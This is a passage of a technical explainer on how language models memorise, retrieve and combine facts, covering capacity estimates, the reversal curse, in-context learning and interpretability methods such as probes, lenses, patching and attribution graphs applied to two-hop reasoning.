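Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter with a different design. They trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. For such a dataset $X$ and a trained model $\hat{\theta}$, the amount memorised is

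$$\text{mem} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat{\theta})$$

where $H(X)$ is the information in the strings and $H(X \mid \hat{\theta})$ is what someone would still need to reconstruct them with the model's help. As the researchers added more strings, this amount rose and then stopped rising. The point at which it stopped is the capacity. Using twice as many binary digits for each parameter raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused.

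The two figures do not contradict each other, because the studies counted different things. Morris and colleagues' test counts any improvement in predicting the next token of a string from the tokens before it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's test, the model has to connect a name to particular values, which training presented in many different sentences. Storing facts in that more usable form probably takes more capacity. The studies also differed in training time, model size and numerical precision. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels in place of random strings and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter probably varies with the kind of data.

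Take a model with 8 billion parameters and the lower of the two main estimates:

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 16 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 2 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes}$$

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 2 gigabytes, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 3,500 times the lower figure. Text is very repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much the model must lose, but it clearly cannot keep a copy of everything. Still, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the factual content of the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This estimate depends on their guess about how many bits of knowledge a word carries.

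Real models show the same dependence on size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution began. If the year could be any of 500, the answer carries about 9 bits, and reasoning cannot supply them. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models of a given size did no better than older ones, although their reasoning had improved greatly. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which would tend to make the relation with size look cleaner. However, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also finds that recall depends on model size, as well as on how often the topic comes up.

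A model can compute more without gaining parameters by reusing its layers. Ouro, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), passes each token through the same 24 layers four times. With 1.4 billion parameters, it scored 79% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73% for a Qwen model with 4 billion. On MMLU, a broad exam that relies more on knowledge, Ouro scored 67% and the Qwen model 73%. The two models had different training data, so this is weak evidence that reusing the same weights helps more with working things out than with storing facts.

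### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

A model may hold a fact and still fail to produce it. In a 2023 paper on knowledge storage and extraction, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce it almost word for word, but their accuracy on the new questions could be close to zero. Training on several versions of each biography, with the sentences reworded and reordered, largely solved the problem. For this reason, Karmim, Martí and colleagues used five versions of each biography in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), and their models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts.

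Wording matters because it affects where a fact appears in the model's activations. After training on varied wordings of each biography, a classifier could read a person's employer from the vector at the name, much as it can read Michael Jordan's sport at "Jordan". After training on a single wording, the employer could be read only after other parts of the biography. The weights still held the information, but the model needed a lead-in such as "She studied at … and then worked for …" to retrieve it, and an ordinary question does not include one.

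The order in which a fact is stated causes a similar problem, which Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the reversal curse. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

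The key-value picture makes this failure less surprising. Training on "A is B" strengthens a route from the representation of A to the word B. A route from B to A needs different keys and values, which that training sentence doesn't directly build. Berglund and colleagues found that the models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the models can handle the logic.

A third difficulty arises when the model must work out the answer from a stored fact. In a companion paper, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could state invented people's birth dates perfectly, then asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, or which of two people was born first. The models did poorly unless they had been trained on written steps and wrote out the relevant dates before answering. Producing "October" from a name takes one lookup, but to answer "even" directly,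 the network must retrieve the month and then use it before producing the first word. Wang, Chen and colleagues found, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, that models sometimes took a shortcut to an answer instead of retrieving facts that they held and that a reasoning question required. Artificially strengthening the recall improved their reasoning.

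These experiments mostly used small models or models from 2023, but the difficulty in learning from a single statement was still present in 2025. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either through further training or in the prompt. The model generally handled reversals and simple deductions better when the facts were in the prompt, although further training did produce reversals for facts that belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge. Adding the missing inferences to the training text narrowed the gap.

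Developers now address the wording problem in their training data. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025), a large open model, describes rewriting knowledge-rich text in different styles. In one test, a model trained once on ten rewritten versions answered about 29% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with about 24% after ten passes over the original text. Capable models have also become much better at using stored facts without writing anything first, as Greenblatt's two-hop results show. But a 2026 model that answers a question about a famous person in both directions has probably seen the fact stated both ways, so its answers don't show that it can now reverse what it learns. The best-supported view is that wide coverage and varied wording hide these failures for common facts, and that they are more likely to appear with a fact that training text states rarely and always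 in the same way.

### Facts that no document stated

Training can also leave a model with a fact that appeared nowhere in its data. In "Connecting the Dots", Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". No document identified the place. Afterwards, the models could say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there commonly eat, without writing any reasoning first.

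They found similar results for other kinds of hidden structure. After training on single coin flips, a model could identify a coin as biased. After training on pairs of a number and the output of an unnamed function, it could write down the function and compute its inverse. The results were unreliable, particularly for the smaller model and for complicated structures. But the models often did better after this training than when the researchers put the same kind of examples in a prompt instead, so this ability is not just a weaker form of learning from the prompt.

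The model combined the distances during training, while its weights were still changing, so afterwards it needs only to recall the result rather than reason about the distances. Each distance changed the weights slightly, and the changes that many distances had in common favoured Paris. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that in several such experiments the extra training had a fairly crude effect. It added nearly the same vector to the activations on every prompt, which pushed the model towards one general concept. The experiments still matter for implicit knowledge because they show that the weights can come to hold a conclusion that the model can put into words, without any text that argues for it.

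### Learning while the weights stay fixed

All the knowledge considered so far entered the weights during training. But a system can still learn after its weights stop changing, as Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell showed in 1990. Their paper, "Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn", was about recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each step.

The argument starts from an ordinary learning network. Its weights $w$ change after each example, with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, by some rule

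$$w_{t+1} = w_t + g(w_t, x_t, y_t)$$

Both $w$ and a set of activations are lists of numbers that change over time, so a second, larger network can hold $w$ in its activations and approximate the rule $g$ with fixed weights. As examples come in, its activations change as the first network's weights would have, and its answers improve in the same way. Cotter and Conwell proved that such a network can approximate most of the learning methods then in use, and demonstrated this by converting a standard learning network into a fixed-weight one. They concluded that a system can show learning without changing its connections.

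Language models do something of this kind when a user puts examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues called it in-context learning when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020. If a prompt defines three invented words and uses each in a sentence, the model can often use a fourth correctly after one definition. The stored keys and values of the earlier tokens take the place of the recurrent network's changing activations. Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on many sets of examples, each generated by a different linear function. The transformers' weights were then fixed. Given examples from a new function, they predicted further values about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method.

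Researchers disagree about what happens in the network during in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) argued that attention can carry out gradient descent, the method by which networks are normally trained. Suppose that a prompt gives $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and that we want to predict the output for a new input $x_q$ with a simple model $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction is

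$$w\,x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an attention head without softmax. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys and the example outputs are the values. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and a step size of 0.4, gradient descent gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$ and predicts 6 for an input of 3. The head computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which matches the trained model's prediction without changing any weights.

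This shows what attention could do, and von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such problems did something very similar. But Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that in-context learning and actual gradient descent behaved differently in a large language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For example, the two differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples.

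Dherin and colleagues (2025), in "Learning without training", made a more general claim about an implicit weight update. Let $a$ be the vector that attention passes to the feed-forward network without the examples, and $a + \delta$ the vector it passes with them. If $W$ is the first matrix of the feed-forward network, then

$$W(a + \delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}$$

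So the examples have exactly the same effect as a small change to the weights. The equation is correct, but it would hold for any text that changed the vector, including text with nothing to learn from. $\Delta W$ also depends on $a$, so it differs for every token, and the network never stores it. The equation is useful for analysing a transformer, but it does not show that the model learns from its prompt the way it learned in training.

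Another possibility is that examples mostly determine which of its existing abilities a model uses. Min and colleagues (2022) gave models classification examples with random labels and found that accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the models took the type of task from the prompt and relied on their training for the rest. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* cites evidence that a small set of attention heads carries a representation of the task to the position where the model recalls the answer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models would follow examples with consistently swapped labels, even though these contradicted their training. In-context learning probably covers several processes, and learning linear functions, as in Garg's experiments, tests a different one from doing a familiar task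 with a few examples.

What a model learns from its context, unlike what it learns in training, is lost when the context ends. If a user writes that her colleague Ana has moved to Oslo, the model can combine this with what its weights hold and work out Ana's time zone. To do this it uses stored keys and values, which in Llama 3 8B, at the usual precision, take 128 kilobytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 16 gigabytes of weights. Once the software deletes these keys and values, nothing about Ana remains in the model, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

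Products that seem to remember earlier conversations usually save some text and insert it into the new prompt. The model processes that text again and has no access to anything else the user said in those conversations. To put a fact in the weights, a developer has to train the model further. This makes the fact permanent, but the model may then be able to recall it only in the direction and kind of wording used in training, even if it could reverse the fact and combine it freely with others when it was in the prompt.

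## How researchers test where a computation happens

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but the answer alone does not show how the network reached it. Researchers can investigate this by controlling the conditions under which the model answers, reading information from its activations, or changing the activations to see whether the answer changes. Controlling the conditions reveals the least about the steps inside the network and changing activations reveals the most, but all three methods can mislead.

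### Testing behaviour

In the simplest test, researchers tell the model to answer without writing any steps, as Greenblatt did. A correct answer shows that the model did not need to write "Texas" first, but not that the network represented Texas at all. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, since a model that fails with one prompt format may succeed with another.

To rule out memorised answers, experimenters hold some combinations out of training. For example, the training text might state that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but never mention Dallas and Austin together. Outside researchers cannot control what a commercial model is trained on, so they either train a model on invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did, or drop questions whose opening name and answer probably appeared together in the training text, as Yang and colleagues did. *Opening the Black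 Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites work in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed such shortcuts.

If a model answers a held-out combination correctly, it did not copy the answer from a document. It may still have joined the facts during training rather than when answering the question, as happened in the models that learned that "City 50337" was Paris. If a model fails on held-out combinations, it may be unable to combine facts, or it may have stored one of them in a form that it does not retrieve when given the question.

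Experimenters can also add filler tokens to vary the number of token positions before the answer. A rise in accuracy is not enough to show hidden computation on the problem, because Baherwani and colleagues found a gain in one test even when the filler positions could not access the question. The experimenter also has to show that the gain disappears when the filler positions cannot access the question. If filler tokens do not improve accuracy, the model may never have learned to use the extra positions.

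### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations. Suppose a researcher records the vector $h$ at the last word of many prompts about cities and trains a linear probe to predict the state. The probe learns a vector $w_s$ and a constant $b_s$ for each state $s$, and picks the state with the highest score $w_s \cdot h + b_s$. If it picks Texas for the Dallas prompt, the vector contains enough information to recover "Texas". But the vector may contain only "Dallas", because a probe trained on Dallas prompts labelled "Texas" can learn to map Dallas to Texas itself, even if the network never does.

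John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe learns on its own. Here, the researcher would give every city a random state, so that Dallas might count as Ohio in all the prompts, and train a second probe on these labels. The network has no information about the random labels, so this probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

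$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A 95% score on the real states is weak evidence about the network if the probes also score 90% on the random ones, but much stronger evidence if they score only 20% on those. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer could learn random labels for words nearly as well as real parts of speech, while linear probes were much worse at the random labels. Researchers can also test a probe only on cities left out of its training data.

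Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, the classifier in Google DeepMind's study of athletes would identify Michael Jordan's sport from the vector at "Jordan" even if the rest of the sentence was about his height. A linear probe can also miss information that the network holds in a more complicated form.

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the vector $h^l$ at an intermediate layer $l$:

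$$\text{LogitLens}(h^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^l)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. If "Texas" ranked high in the middle layers of the Dallas prompt and "Austin" overtook it near the end, that would suggest an intermediate step. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they would with a probe.

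The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the last one. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this is why it gives uninterpretable results in earlier layers. An unreadable list therefore does not mean that the layer holds no useful information. The tuned lens, from Nora Belrose and colleagues (2023), corrects for the change of coordinates with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

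$$\text{TunedLens}(h^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h^l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes early layers easier to read, but it biases the reading toward the final answer and away from the steps that lead to it. The lens could learn to turn "Dallas" and "capital" into "Austin" at a layer where the network has not yet done so. The Jacobian lens instead calculates its matrix from each layer's effect on the model's later outputs.

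All these lenses return words whatever the vector contains, because softmax turns any list of numbers, even random ones, into token probabilities. A list of words is therefore no evidence that the activation is word-like. The output is more informative if "Texas" ranks high on the Dallas prompt and "California" ranks high when the prompt mentions Oakland instead.

### Describing an activation in prose

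Some newer tools describe activations in whole sentences. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model, often a further-trained copy of the one under study, that answers questions about activations inserted into its prompt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also discusses the opposite error, where a description includes plausible details that the activation does not support.

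A decoder that describes activations in words can add details from its own knowledge. If a vector contains only "Dallas", a decoder asked about the state can still reply "Texas". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two decoding methods for this problem. Llama 3.1 8B, given the original text and the question but no activations, averaged 64% on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A decoder trained to read activations also scored 64%, and a method without such training scored 38%. High scores on these questions therefore do not show that a decoder has learned anything from the activations beyond what is in the original text.

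They then trained a model on facts about invented people with invented attributes. Neither method could recover any of these facts from the model's activations. In a further experiment, only the decoder had learned about the people, not the model under study. The two methods now gave the "right" attribute in between 12% and 50% of cases, although the activations could not have contained it. Some of these answers will have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful decoder should not have named the attributes at all.

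Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to tie the description more closely to the activation. They trained two networks together. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the second, $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

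$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

For the Claude models they studied, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 70% for a version trained separately on a Qwen model. The texts must therefore carry a good deal of information about the activations, but a substantial share of their claims about the input were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

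The descriptions are in ordinary prose because the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, and the style of those summaries persisted. They added this step because the first network wrote nonsense when they began with plain copies of the model. A readable description therefore does not show that the activation itself has the form of a sentence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to change what a model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the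 change worked only about half the time. This result is evidence that the description captured something the model used, which reading the description alone could not have shown.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. If the model then stops giving the right answer, it needed something the component supplied. But the change may also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use and disrupt later computations. For example, a model that no longer answers "Austin" may have lost the ability to name any city. Researchers therefore check that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly, and compare the effect with that of ablating other components of similar size.

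A component may have contributed to an answer even if the model still gives that answer after the component is ablated. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer could make up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Hochman and colleagues found second routes to the same fact, which might hide the effect of an ablation in a similar way.

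Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher could run the prompt about Dallas and insert an activation from the same prompt about Oakland. If the model writes "Sacramento", the inserted vector carries information that later layers can use to produce the capital. But the vector may also encode the city's name, so a direct association between Oakland and Sacramento would explain the result equally well. To test for an intermediate step, the researcher has to change only the part of the vector that represents the state.

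Such narrow patches can go wrong in a less obvious way, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose that $u$ and $w$ are two perpendicular directions of length one in the residual stream. The value along $u$ is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do respond to the value along $w$, but in normal runs it is always zero. A researcher who looks for the state might settle on the diagonal direction $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, because the value along $v$ also differs between the two states. Patching along $v$ from California to Texas adds

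$$\big(v \cdot (h_{\text{California}} - h_{\text{Texas}})\big)\,v = \big(v \cdot (-2u)\big)\,v = -(u + w)$$

to the Texas vector. The value along $u$ changes from 1 to 0, which has no effect. The value along $w$ changes from 0 to −1, which can change the answer. The patch appears to show that the model reads the state from $v$, although it works through a direction that never carries the state in normal use. If the researcher replaced the whole vector instead, the value along $w$ would stay at zero and the answer would not change. Comparing the two patches can therefore expose the error.

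### Attribution graphs and the Dallas experiment

Anthropic's study of the Dallas prompt combined reading with intervention, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Single units in a feed-forward network often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for these networks, called a cross-layer transcoder. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading passages in which it is active.

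An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other on one prompt. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which each unit of that activity raises the input to $t$. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can contain millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

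For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated another group of features, which made the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the Texas features together favoured "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes a substitute network, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Claude by suppressing groups of features, setting each to a negative multiple of its normal activity. The effects were too selective to come from general damage. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the group that favours capitals largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the group that favours capitals, while the Texas features stayed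 much the same. When the researchers suppressed the group that favours capitals, the model wrote something that was not a capital.

To make the model write "Sacramento", the researchers first found the California features by running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then activated those features in place of the Texas ones while the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Because they swapped only the state features, the result is much better evidence for an intermediate step than a patch that also brings in "Oakland". The researchers could also insert features for places that are not US states, but they had to activate some of these more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the model's computation.

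The swap shows that Claude has a route from a representation of the state to its capital, but not how much that route contributes when nobody intervenes. The researchers pushed features below zero, and in such experiments they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The California features may also make "Sacramento" more likely directly, without the model looking up a capital. One could test this by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city. If the features represent California, the model should write "Los Angeles".

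The graphs are limited more broadly by how well the substitute network matches the original. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute alone predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each graph, the researchers add the remaining error as extra nodes so that the outputs match exactly, but nobody can say what these nodes represent. Even then, the two networks may produce the same output through different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both networks, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over the following layers.

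A graph also takes the attention proportions as given, so it does not show why the model attended to one position rather than another. When Claude chose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature at the correct option but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. By default, the graph also leaves out features that another feature has switched off, even when the answer depends on their being off. In Claude, for example, familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. The model may therefore have performed a step even if the graph contains no path for it.

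### Locating a computation

To place a computation, researchers need behavioural and causal results that agree:

| Where the work happens | Behaviour | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The model answers at once, but often only when the training text linked the question to the answer | Changing the intermediate item in the activations leaves the answer unchanged |
| In one forward pass | The model answers held-out combinations at once, without filler | Changing the intermediate item changes the answer to match |
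| Across extra positions | Accuracy rises with filler | The gain disappears when the filler positions cannot read the question, and changing an intermediate result there changes the answer |
| In the text | The model succeeds only when it writes out the steps | Changing a written step changes the answer to match |

The cases in the first two rows are the hardest to tell apart by behaviour, because a model that joined the facts during training may answer a held-out combination without using the intermediate item. Changing that item in the activations can distinguish the two cases, provided the change works through a route the model normally uses. If the answer doesn't change, the evidence is weaker, since the researcher may have altered the wrong part of the activation or another route may have compensated for the change.

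Claude answered the Dallas prompt with "Austin" immediately, without written steps or filler. The swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento" shows that at least some of the computation happens in the forward pass. The direct path from Dallas to Austin suggests that training also stored part of the answer as an association, but the experiments do not establish how much each route contributes.

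## Combining stored facts without writing anything down

Claude's answer to the Dallas prompt shows that a model can join two facts in a forward pass, but it is a single case. To find out how widely models can do this, researchers test them on large sets of two-hop questions. If a relation $r$ is a function that leads from one item to another, a two-hop question about an item $e$ asks for

$$a = r_2(r_1(e)), \qquad \text{with the bridge } b = r_1(e)$$

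In the Tesla question, $e$ is Tesla, $r_1$ gives a person's age at death, $b$ is 86, $r_2$ gives the element with a given atomic number, and $a$ is radon.

Researchers can first ask a model for $r_1(e)$ and $r_2(b)$ separately. If it gets both right but the combined question wrong, it has stored both facts but failed to combine them. Ofir Press and colleagues called the proportion of such failures the compositionality gap, and found that it did not shrink as models grew to 175 billion parameters.

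A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have stored it as a single fact or produced it from a correlation. For example, a model asked for the native language of the author of a novel with a French title can output "French" without identifying the author. The model composed the two facts only if it found $b$ and then applied $r_2$.

### Models that find the bridge but do not use it

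Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of both steps in three LLaMA 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. At the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", they applied the logit lens to the vector $h^l$ at each layer $l$. They measured the model's recall of the bridge as the log probability the lens gave to the first token of his name.

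The comparison prompt was the same except that it named a song he did not sing, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, recall was higher for the right song in 71% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Chance would give 50%.

To see whether the models used the bridge, Yang and colleagues moved $h^l$ very slightly in the direction that most increased recall. They then checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so a tenfold increase in size improved the models' recall of the bridge but not their use of it.

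For the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of prompts. This adds little to the separate success rates of 71% and 64%, which would produce about 45% if the two tests were unrelated, though it is well above the 25% expected by chance. Results also varied widely by type of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. The method examines one layer at a time, so it may underestimate the models, and it does not measure whether their answers were right.

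Several of the same researchers later built the test set that excludes likely shortcuts, and counted only questions for which the model knew each separate fact. The best models correctly answered about 80% of these without written steps when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that models often identify the bridge too late. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, so that the layers in between process it a second time. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such change produced the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers per question, so some of these successes may be luck. In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked more often at the last position of the prompt, where the network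 looks up the second fact, than at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. This suggests that the second lookup failed more often than the first.

### A fact in the wrong layers

Because layers run in order, a model can store a fact and be unable to use it. In the question "Which element has atomic number 86?", the number enters at the first layer, so early layers can look up radon, much as early layers in Pythia look up an athlete's sport. In the Tesla question, the network first has to identify Tesla and retrieve his age. Suppose it retrieves 86 at layer 20, but the weights that map 86 to radon are in layers 5 to 10. Only layers above 20 can use the number, at that position or any later one, so the network needs another copy of the fact in those layers.

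Boshi Wang and colleagues gave this explanation in 2024 after training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same design to test more cases in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They invented 2,000 items with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop combinations built from only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own. It soon learned the combinations in its training data but began to answer new ones only after much longer training. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

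| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training combinations | Used in training combinations | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Used in training combinations | Rises later still |
| Used in training combinations | Seen only on its own | Near chance throughout |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance throughout |

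The new combinations appeared nowhere in the training data, so in the top two rows the model must have composed the facts. The 40,000 facts form 800,000 two-hop chains, since each fact leads to an item with 20 facts of its own. Storing every fact twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones, takes only 80,000 entries, far fewer than storing every chain. Pan and colleagues attribute the late improvement partly to weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights and so favours the more efficient solution. But training pushes the network to make the upper copy of a fact only if some example uses that fact as the second hop.

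Zhang and colleagues examined what the upper layers learn instead. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the vector at layer 5 already represents the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. The map fitted much less well for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to fetch the bridge and combine it with the second relation. The researchers then trained only the upper layers further on the facts that the model had seen on their own, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens, with no two-hop examples. This substantially raised accuracy in the bottom two rows. Making the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, as in a looped network, also raised it.

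Another of their experiments is evidence that the model really was combining facts when it succeeded. They took a two-hop question and replaced the vector for the bridge with one the model had computed for the same bridge from a different fact. This is like taking "Stevie Wonder" from a question about who wrote another song. Early in training, the replacement usually ruined the answer. Later, the model usually still answered correctly, and this change coincided with its improvement on new combinations. The upper layers had learned to respond to the bridge regardless of which fact had led to it.

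Some evidence suggests that the layer also matters in larger models trained on ordinary text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) report in *Extractive structures learned in pretraining enable generalization on finetuned facts* that such models can learn a new fact in early or late layers, and that the layer affects which conclusions they can draw from it.

The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could not join two invented facts, and the location of the second fact may not fully explain why. Those models could combine a new first fact with a second one learned in their original training, such as who created Python. This fits the second row of the table. With two invented facts, however, the bridge between them was also a new name. A model trained on only a few sentences containing "Hay" may represent the name differently when it is the answer to one question and when it is the subject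 of another. The two facts would then not connect even if each were in a suitable layer.

### What the training text has to contain

If the problem is that training never uses some facts as the second step, changing the training text should help. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried this with a small transformer like GPT-2. In the two-hop questions, the model reads $e$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ in that order, so the earliest it can find the bridge is at the second position. They added a copy of each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moved the fact's subject to the second position and its relation to the third, where $r_2$ stands in a two-hop question.

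With these copies, the model's accuracy at combining facts it had seen only in isolation rose from near zero to 100%. The improvement disappeared when those facts had the new format but the facts used in training combinations did not. When the researchers removed all two-hop examples from training, the model could not answer any new combinations. The placeholder therefore seems to help the model extend a procedure learned from some facts to others in the same format, but it does not teach composition.

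This result does not follow directly from the explanation about layers. The placeholder changes the position of a fact, but the fact's subject still enters at the first layer, so the lower layers could still look it up. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the network to process both groups of facts the same way, but they measured only accuracy. Their main experiment also used only 200 items and 20 relations. With 2,000 items and 200 relations, the model learned more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

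Another proposal is to add training examples that map each bridge to itself, such as "Stevie Wonder is Stevie Wonder". *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical setting, two-hop reasoning requires such examples. Not every transformer needs them, because Zhang's model learned to compose without them. Pengxiao Lin and colleagues used this method to train models that answered simple two-hop questions without seeing any combined examples, but concluded that the models had learned a direct route from the subject to the answer. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of the method on their more complicated task, and it failed.

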